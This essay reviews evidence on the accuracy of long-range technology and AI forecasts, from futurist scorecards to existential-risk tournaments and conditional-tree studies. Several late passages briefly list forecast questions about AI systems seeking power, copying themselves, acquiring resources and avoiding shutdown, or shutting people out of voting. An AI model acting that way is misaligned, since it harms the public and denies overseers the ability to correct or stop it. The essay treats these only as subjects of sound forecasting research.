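Even deciding what counts as a prediction takes judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, as Arb had done. GPT-4o found between six and 17 predictions on different runs. A newer model, o1, was more consistent. It found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had found and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb did. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which may explain some of the agreement.

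Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than these older ones because the forecasters surveyed experts, weighed arguments and practised stating probabilities. He may be right, but the extra work helps only if the crucial inputs are known. In a long report on AI timelines that he relies on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, which forecasters still have to guess.

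### 86% or 7%

A much harsher assessment starts from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and counts a prediction as correct only if it came true as written. Several people on the list, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Among those who could be scored, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions correct, followed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%.

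Kurzweil's admirers say that 86% of his predictions were right. They count 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. The article that popularised this figure cites a list of predictions on Wikipedia, but under a strict grading of that list, only four of 59 were correct. Counting slightly late predictions as correct can't explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from generous readings of what Kurzweil said or of what happened.

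Two volunteer reviews of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions fall in between. Karnofsky reports that volunteers judged about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. But volunteers could choose which predictions to rate, so adding up their votes doesn't give the share of predictions that were true. If the votes for each prediction are averaged instead, only three of the 105 predictions for 2019 round to "true". That test is arguably too strict, because a prediction that half the raters call true and half call weakly true would narrowly miss.

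The harsh assessment and Karnofsky's disagree partly because they cover different forecasters and partly because they use different grading rules. Professional futurists have a reason to make startling claims, and Kurzweil made many by extending exponential trends. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. The worldwide increase was about 0.3 years per year, and much of that came from poorer countries catching up. Arb also accepted some statements that something "may well" happen, which a strict grader would not count as predictions.

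The grader who gave the harsh assessment also named some people who forecast well, such as the Microsoft executives who foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become more important than any operating system. These people understood the technology in detail, while most of the futurists did not. That difference plausibly explains their success, but the evidence is weak because the grader remembered them for having been right, and most of them were looking only five or ten years ahead.

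### Weapons for 2020

In the most favourable study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti examined 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments in total, at least four for each forecast, and could give partial credit. For example, six of the seven who assessed the forecast of a combat aircraft with tilting rotors gave it half credit, and the other gave none. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high".

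Kott and Perconti's rules help to explain why. They left out publications with few technical details and statements that were too vague to assess. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested working system, a company offered one for sale, or anyone was using one even experimentally. Armies did not have to adopt it, because the two reasoned that adoption depends on wars and politics, which people should forecast separately.

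When a source wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a statement that it would be available, which worked against the forecasters. Someone who said "possibly" to mean a 40% chance, and was right 40% of the time, would have looked inaccurate despite being perfectly calibrated.

An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti describe, found much lower success rates: about 38% for technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead, and only 14% for longer ones. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted year, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 looks 25 years ahead, so the event had to occur within seven and a half years of 2020. If a working system appeared in 2008, the forecast would fail this test but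 pass Kott and Perconti's.

Fye's rule allows larger errors for longer-range forecasts, but those forecasts still did worse. This is fairly good evidence that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, although the short-range and long-range forecasts were about different things.

Accuracy also varies by subject. When Albright's experts graded *The Year 2000*, they judged about 80% of the predictions about computers and communication correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti also found a large difference in accuracy between predictions about information technologies and those about technologies with physical effects. A technology's effects on society seem to be harder to predict than the technology itself. Fewer than half of the predictions Americans made about technology between 1890 and 1940 came true, and the ones about its effects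 were less accurate than the rest.

Together, these studies are good evidence that people can make useful forecasts about technology 20 or 30 years ahead. They give little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are, because the hit rate can change severalfold depending on what counts as a near miss or how wide a date window is allowed. Forecasts of computing have done well, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI capabilities, but early forecasts of AI did not do as well.

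### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

For years the standard evidence on AI forecasts was *How we're predicting AI* (2015), a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala first published in 2012. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

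The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong produced new figures.

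| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though the data are sparse and differences between groups don't show which is more accurate.

The collection also contained duplicates, entries gathered in a biased way and survey results counted as one person's prediction. After AI Impacts removed these and added some missing predictions, its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* had only 65 entries. The surveys matter because people who make public statements may have unusually exciting views. AI Impacts finds that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people. A 1970s survey by Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people as the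 known public predictions from before 1980, and most of the computer scientists who answered did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as a single prediction.

All six individual predictions from before 1980 gave AI less than 30 years, and all six were wrong. Those predictions alone suggest that early forecasters were overoptimistic, but Michie's respondents were right about 2014. We can't yet judge most later predictions because their dates have not arrived. AI Impacts finds that people before and after 2000 predicted AI a similar number of years ahead, which is a reason to suspect that they were not responding much to evidence about the date. Even so, if people keep predicting AI in 20 years, the prediction will eventually be right.

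AI Impacts also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. It found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait.

### Testing a method on the past

We can test forecasting methods as well as grade the forecasts people made. A *backtest* runs a method on past data as if the later outcomes were unknown, so it can give feedback on a ten-year forecast in an afternoon. To test whether extrapolating computing power is a good way to forecast AI, someone could fit a trend to test scores and computing power up to 2015, extend it to 2025 and compare the result with the real scores. They could then repeat this from 2005 and 2010 to see whether the method beats a forecast of no change each time.

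It is difficult to run a backtest as though the outcomes were unknown. The climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were written before the warming occurred, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit it. Someone running a backtest today would choose computing power as the input because everyone now knows it mattered. In 2005 they might have chosen the number of AI researchers, progress in brain science, or the speed of a single processor, which had grown exponentially for decades but was about to start growing much more slowly.

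Trying more inputs makes a lucky match more likely. If 20 candidate inputs are all useless, but each has a 10% chance of matching the test period by luck, two will match on average.

Chance that at least one matches = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A researcher who tries several inputs and publishes only the one that worked will appear to have found a good method. Researchers usually guard against this by settling on the method before looking at the test period and reporting every version they tried. Testing the method in a field where nobody involved knows the outcome also helps.

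Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. "Will a chatbot have 100 million users by 2025?" is a natural question for a backtest now, but few people would have thought to ask it in 2010, so including it hints that the answer is yes. Questions that people wrote at the time are safer. Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would make a decent set, because they chose them in 1967 and more than half of the forecasts failed.

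### Language models that may already know the answer

A language model can answer thousands of backtest questions in an hour, but telling it to imagine that it is 2010 doesn't remove what it learned from text written since. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of *temporal leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model, make claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

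A small leak can make a model look noticeably better than it is. For example, a model that would have a Brier score of 0.20 without the leak might have memorized the answers to 10% of the questions and score zero on those.

Brier score with leakage = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18

If it remembers 30%, the score falls to 0.14. That would be a large improvement for a real forecaster, but it would not help with a question about 2040.

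Giving the model a search engine can also expose it to later information. A page dated 2015 may contain a later correction or a sidebar of recent headlines. Even if no page contains later text, the engine may rank a forgotten article highly because its subject later became important. The set of questions can also give the answers away. Like the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, a question about whether something will happen by 2040 will usually resolve early only if the answer is yes. A model that always predicts yes would therefore appear very accurate in a backtest built from early resolutions.

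Paleka and colleagues also worry that, even if nothing leaked, a good test score may not carry over to real forecasting. A model might do well because many questions had the same underlying cause, or because it copied the predictions of people who had already thought about the questions.

The cleanest solution is to use only outcomes that became public after the model's training data ended. Vivalt (2026) did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* by giving language models the plans that researchers had registered before running economics experiments and asking the models to predict the results. The models had no access to search, and the papers had first appeared after the models' reported training cut-offs. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts of results from 21 papers. The table gives the average squared error, measured in standard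 deviations of each outcome.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The model's error was about 39% lower than the better baseline's. Vivalt acknowledges that some results may have leaked anyway and looked for signs of this. The models flagged no results from the study's papers as remembered, but they did flag some from papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. A few papers with large errors account for most of the average, so removing a paper whose results had leaked would change the average little.

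Vivalt's precautions are good, but they can't remove every kind of selection bias. Two language models wrote and reviewed 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 matched a usable result closely enough to be included in the main analysis. If economists tend to report the more predictable outcomes, the analysis would overstate how well models forecast. Stricter date requirements also leave less data. Only 21 of the 36 papers in the January sample were new enough to use with GPT-6 Astra.

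Testing a model on events after its training data ends works for results that arrive within months. For a forecast 20 years ahead, a clean test of a model trained on text up to 2025 would have to wait until 2045. The alternative is to train a model only on text from before 2006 and ask it about 2026. Such a model would have much less to learn from, and its builders would have to make sure the old text contained no later editions, footnotes or catalogue entries. They would also have to choose its questions without using what they know about the past 20 years.

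## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to believe about distant ones?

RAND has proposed giving more weight to long-term AI forecasts from people whose near-term forecasts were more accurate. This would avoid waiting decades to see who was right, but it works only if skill at near-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament partly to find out whether it does.

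### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. Some of the 172 questions were due to resolve within three years, while others concerned dates as late as 2100. Participants went through four stages, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

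The discussions changed few minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about existential risk. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, which could have raised their estimates. This is only a guess, but a reason not to treat 6% as the view of experts in general.

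### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

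As individuals, neither experts nor superforecasters beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between experts and superforecasters. But there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change baseline, and they did not beat the trend baseline.

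The success of the baselines shows that a good near-term record is not always evidence about distant questions. From 2022 to 2025, a "no change" rule was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster. The same rule implies that humanity will survive to 2100, but its record should not count as evidence about extinction, because it would give the same answer however dangerous the world became. A person's record could be better evidence, but only if it reflects an understanding of causes that will still matter later in the century.

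Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were closer on both of these, but the experts were closer on AI. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in each field, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This could be a coincidence, but it shows how much the choice of questions can affect which group looks more accurate.

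### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, the more accurate quarters didn't consistently favour either high or low estimates.

Weighting the tournament's participants by their short-run accuracy would therefore do little to settle whether an extinction estimate of 6% or 1% is closer to the truth. For example, if the more accurate and less accurate halves of a panel both have a median estimate of 2%, giving the more accurate half twice the weight leaves the panel's median at 2%.

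Individual examples can suggest otherwise. A commenter on the tournament's announcement listed some forecasters who had done especially well in a separate contest, including the group Samotsvety, and noted that their estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because they also thought the risk was high.

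### Four surprises about AI

The near-zero correlations are for individuals. As groups, experts and superforecasters differed sharply on four questions about AI. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

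| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities.

Experts = 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters = 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

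Ratio = 0.0020 ÷ 0.000031 ≈ 65

On that assumption, the results favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But the outcomes have an obvious common cause, since language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. If all four outcomes reflect that single surprise, together they are no stronger as evidence than one of the ratios in the table, or between 2 and 4 to 1. If the correlation between the questions were 0.5, the formula used earlier for questions that share a cause would make the four equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio would be roughly 5 to 1. These lower ratios are more believable than 65 to 1.

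The experts also did well only in comparison with the other group. Someone who had given each outcome a 50% chance would have assigned a probability of 0.0625 to all four happening, about 31 times the experts' figure. The institute highlighted these results because they were surprising, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither 65 to 1 nor 3 to 1 applies directly to the groups' estimates of extinction. Suppose we start with even odds on which group is right about AI benchmarks, and whichever group is right has a 60% chance of also being closer to the truth about extinction. (A 50% chance would mean no connection at all.)

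Chance that the experts are closer on extinction, at 3 to 1 = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55%

Chance that the experts are closer on extinction, at 65 to 1 = 0.985 × 0.6 + 0.015 × 0.4 ≈ 60%

Making the benchmark evidence more than 20 times as strong raises the answer by only five percentage points. The answer can never exceed 60%, because that is the assumed strength of the connection, and we can't learn that strength from the benchmark results.

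An extinction estimate also depends on steps that benchmarks don't test. Imagine a superforecaster who gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and thinks it would carry a 3% risk of extinction, and an expert who puts those figures at 25% and 12%. If both ignore the risk from slower progress, their overall estimates are 0.3% and 3%. Once they know that progress is rapid, the estimates become 3% and 12%. The superforecaster was further from the truth about the pace and has to make the larger proportional change. Their estimates still differ by a factor of four because they disagree about what very capable AI would do and whether people could control it.

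### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock has some evidence from 25-year forecasts that he collected in 1988 and 1997 as a side project to his study of political experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last came due in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly but do change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved yes.

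The researchers classed people as experts if they worked on the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Base-rate rule | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
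| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Experts predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers more accurately than non-experts did. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they weren't simply more alarmed. On borders, experts were no more accurate than non-experts.

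Forecasters' scores get worse with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in ten, which makes the questions harder. Comparing their error with the base-rate rule's allows for this, and their advantage over the rule also shrinks. Nuclear experts' error was about 67% lower than the rule's at ten years and 50% lower at 25. On borders, forecasters' error was about 36% lower at ten years and 12% lower at 25. These percentages are approximate because the published scores are heavily rounded.

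One possible explanation is that specialists understand the materials and engineering needed to build a bomb better than political scientists understand why borders move. If so, AI experts might do better on questions close to their technical work than on questions about how governments would react to a dangerous system. That would fit their smaller errors on the four AI outcomes, but two political subjects are weak evidence for a general rule.

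The evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the forecasts depend on the same few events. Only three countries declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea after its test in 2006. The main statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of country, survey year and time span as separate, even though the same event can appear in several of them. Pakistan's tests, for example, count as a success for the 1997 forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants had to give longer time spans at least as high a probability as shorter ones, so anyone who was right about Pakistan at five years would also do well at 25. Some of the apparent link between short-range and long-range accuracy therefore comes from how the questions were set up.

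Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Participants judged roughly one country a minute, on a scale with no options between zero and 10%. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which long-range forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. The study is decent evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast politics beyond a few years, but it can't show how often such skill exists.

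The questions about nuclear war are closer to the problem with extinction forecasts. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and an 11% chance within 25. Non-experts said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But the experts gave a 29% chance within 50 years and 40% within 100, while non-experts gave 30% and 42%. Since the groups nearly agreed about the distant future, knowing which had been more accurate gave no reason to revise the estimate for 2097.

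The experts' better score also depended on events that could have gone differently. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

### Why was the correlation near zero?

The tournament's two groups disagreed about the distant future but were equally accurate on near-term questions. Accuracy may not have correlated with forecasts about the distant future because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well, especially if a few common causes decided many of them. With 169 people, chance alone would usually produce correlations between −0.15 and 0.15. Even if skill and distant forecasts were related, the measured correlation could easily fall in that range if the accuracy scores mostly reflect luck.

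Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill)

Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4. If skill accounts for half of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.28, large enough to notice. If skill accounts for a tenth, it would be about 0.13, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The null result therefore makes it unlikely that the correlation is strong and the scores measure skill well, but there could still be a moderate correlation obscured by luck in the scores.

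The participants may also have been too similar in skill. The experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, so there may have been few bad forecasters to compare with the good ones. If skill varied only a third as much among participants as in a wider population, a correlation of 0.4 in that population would shrink to about 0.14 in the tournament. We don't know whether skill varied this little, because similar group averages can hide large differences between individuals.

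Including the public would widen the range of skill, but the public's extinction estimates are too unstable to be much use. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that people gave estimates about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. If the participants are all about equally skilled, their records can't show which of them to believe, even if accuracy matters a great deal in the population at large.

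The remaining possibility is that near-term accuracy has little to do with being right about extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most convinced of AI's dangers gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The tournament report, as quoted by a commenter, likewise describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. Answers this similar could hardly have shown which side was right, as with short and long timelines in the AI Digest survey.

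Karger and colleagues think the prospect of embarrassment may explain the pattern. Participants knew they would soon see their short-run scores, but few expected to be judged on a forecast about 2100, so on the long-run questions they may have looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed. If so, someone who forecasts next year carefully may not take the same care over the end of the century. But participants may also have sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only after 2030, which would make their short-run forecasts look ordinary. "Extreme" here means far from other participants' estimates, which might themselves be wrong.

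*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are "more like opinion polls" because the number of things that could change the outcome grows quickly with time. Tetlock's nuclear experts are a counterexample to the general argument, since their knowledge was still useful after 25 years. The description is fairer for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody has yet shown that any group's opinion deserves more weight than another's.

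Too few questions and a lack of relevant ones seem the most likely explanations, and they call for different remedies. More benchmark questions would measure skill at forecasting benchmarks more precisely, but they wouldn't help distinguish between two people who agree about benchmarks and disagree about whether humans can control the systems that score well on them. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

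### What 2030 could show

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the institute will be able to test whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those who did well over eight years hold different views about extinction.

One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). We would learn almost nothing from a "no" about which group understood AI better. Most of the risk forecasts for 2030 have the same weakness, because participants gave such low probabilities that a few uneventful years will provide little evidence about whose forecasts were better.

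Other questions, such as those on hydrogen costs and air capture, repeat subjects from the first round. Someone who was rightly pessimistic about hydrogen in 2024 will probably do well again in 2030, for the same reason. Success on both would show only that one belief held up, not that the person is good at forecasting in general. It would be more informative if accuracy on the early AI benchmarks predicted accuracy on, say, labour force participation in rich countries or the number of deadly public health emergencies.

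The forecasts will also be old by 2030. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many have probably changed their minds about AI since. The 2030 results will show who understood the world well in 2022, but some of those people may no longer hold the views behind their good scores.

If accuracy in the first round turns out to be unrelated to accuracy in 2030, there will be very little reason to use it to decide whom to believe about 2100. A clear relationship would be encouraging, but it would cover only eight years. If first-round accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy in 2030, and accuracy in 2030 has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy in 2050, then the correlation between the first round and 2050 would be only 0.25, unless something else connects them. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to compare first-round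 accuracy with accuracy in 2050, which is still 50 years before the deadline for its extinction questions.

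## Which earlier events can give feedback on a slow question?

Nobody can grade the tournament's extinction forecasts before 2100, but forecasters can get some feedback sooner by asking *intermediate questions*. These resolve within a few years, and their answers should change the forecast on a slower question. For example, LEAP's questions about 2030 could serve as intermediate questions for its questions about 2040.

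### From 30% to 56% or 18%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will do most remote work by 2040. The indicator they choose is whether an AI system will complete 80% of a fixed set of paid freelance projects, without human help, by the end of 2028. They give this a 60% chance if the 2040 claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

Chance of seeing the indicator = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

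Forecast if it appears = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

Forecast if it does not appear = 0.12 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 18%

Weighted by how likely each result is, the two new forecasts average back to the original one.

0.32 × 56.25% + 0.68 × 17.65% = 18% + 12% = 30%

If an indicator's appearance would raise a forecast, its absence must lower it. Suppose someone whose forecast is 30% plans to move to 56% if the indicator appears and to stay at 30% otherwise. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, those two forecasts average about 38%. That person already expects to hold a higher forecast in 2028 than they do now, so they should either raise it now or plan to lower it if the indicator doesn't appear.

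The forecaster should write down the 60% and the 20% before 2028, because both are easy to adjust afterwards. If an AI system passes the test, a sceptic can decide that this was likely even if people keep most remote work, and raise the 20% to 50%, which cuts the new forecast from 56% to 34%. If every system fails, an enthusiast can decide that the test was always too hard for 2028 and lower the 60% to 30%, which leaves the forecast at 27%. Anyone who uses both excuses will stay close to 30% whatever happens. Hickman therefore recommends that people register how they would respond to an event as well as how likely they think it is.

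### Measuring how much an indicator tells us

A useful indicator has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast a lot if it did. One way to combine these is to measure how much uncertainty the answer should remove. For a claim with probability p, a standard measure of uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%.

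Uncertainty now = H(0.30) ≈ 0.611

Expected uncertainty after 2028 = 0.32 × H(0.5625) + 0.68 × H(0.1765) ≈ 0.536

Share removed = (0.611 − 0.536) ÷ 0.611 ≈ 12%

More dramatic events can score worse because they are less likely to happen. An indicator with a 6% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false would raise the forecast to 96% if it appeared. But it has only a 2% chance of appearing, so checking for it removes about 3% of the uncertainty on average. The share of uncertainty removed measures changes in belief, and an answer that removes a lot of uncertainty can still be useless to someone whose decision would stay the same.

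### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for early signs of human extinction from AI. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. Most described a series of signs, each later and stronger than the last. In the resulting *conditional tree*, each branch represents an event happening or not happening, and each path ends in a new estimate of the risk.

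The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions. One expert worried that AI would deprive many people of control over their own lives. The resulting question resolves yes if AI systems do any of several specific things in at least one country by 2030, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a smaller set. They then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question in that set. Eleven experts answered random selections from most of the same set. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about extinction that each question would remove.

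| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, their money, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
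| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters' top two questions each rank so high largely because of one respondent. On the question about AI shutting people out, one superforecaster's answer scored 25%. Removing that answer leaves seven, with a much lower average.

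(8 × 3.55% − 25%) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.5%

That respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of that 0.1% came from scenarios in which the event happened. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the order in the table is only a rough guide.

The method did better at producing a whole set of questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, theirs removed nine times as much of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average (p = 0.025). Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess removed almost none. The researchers acknowledge this is unsurprising, since the people who wrote the popular questions weren't trying to predict extinction.

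The screening may also have discarded good questions. To check, the researchers kept two random questions from the bottom half of both early rankings. The experts later rated one of them, about AI systems buying goods and services by themselves, the second most informative of the seven they saw for 2030. They rated the other, about failing institutions, the least informative of their questions for later dates.

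Questions due sooner were much less informative for the experts. Those due by 2030 removed 0.6% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070. Even their best question for 2030 removed only about a tenth as much as the invented indicator for remote work, so that example now looks optimistic.

Several indicators can be more informative together than alone. Seven superforecasters estimated the risk for every combination of answers to four leading questions. Their estimate would rise to about 11 times its original level if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), anyone can forecast extinction together with four of the indicators, so there is now a public record of how people expect to change their forecasts in response to them.

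### Sceptics and worried experts

The answer to a question may change one person's mind but not the mind of someone who disagrees with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration* held in April and May 2023. In it, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked together to find questions that would explain their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

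The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several worried participants said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public took AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

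The researchers chose a few dozen questions from about 250 ideas, and nearly all of the questions were due by 2030. The question that best narrowed the gap between sceptics and worried participants was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired every sceptic with every worried participant, and the table shows the pair with the median result.

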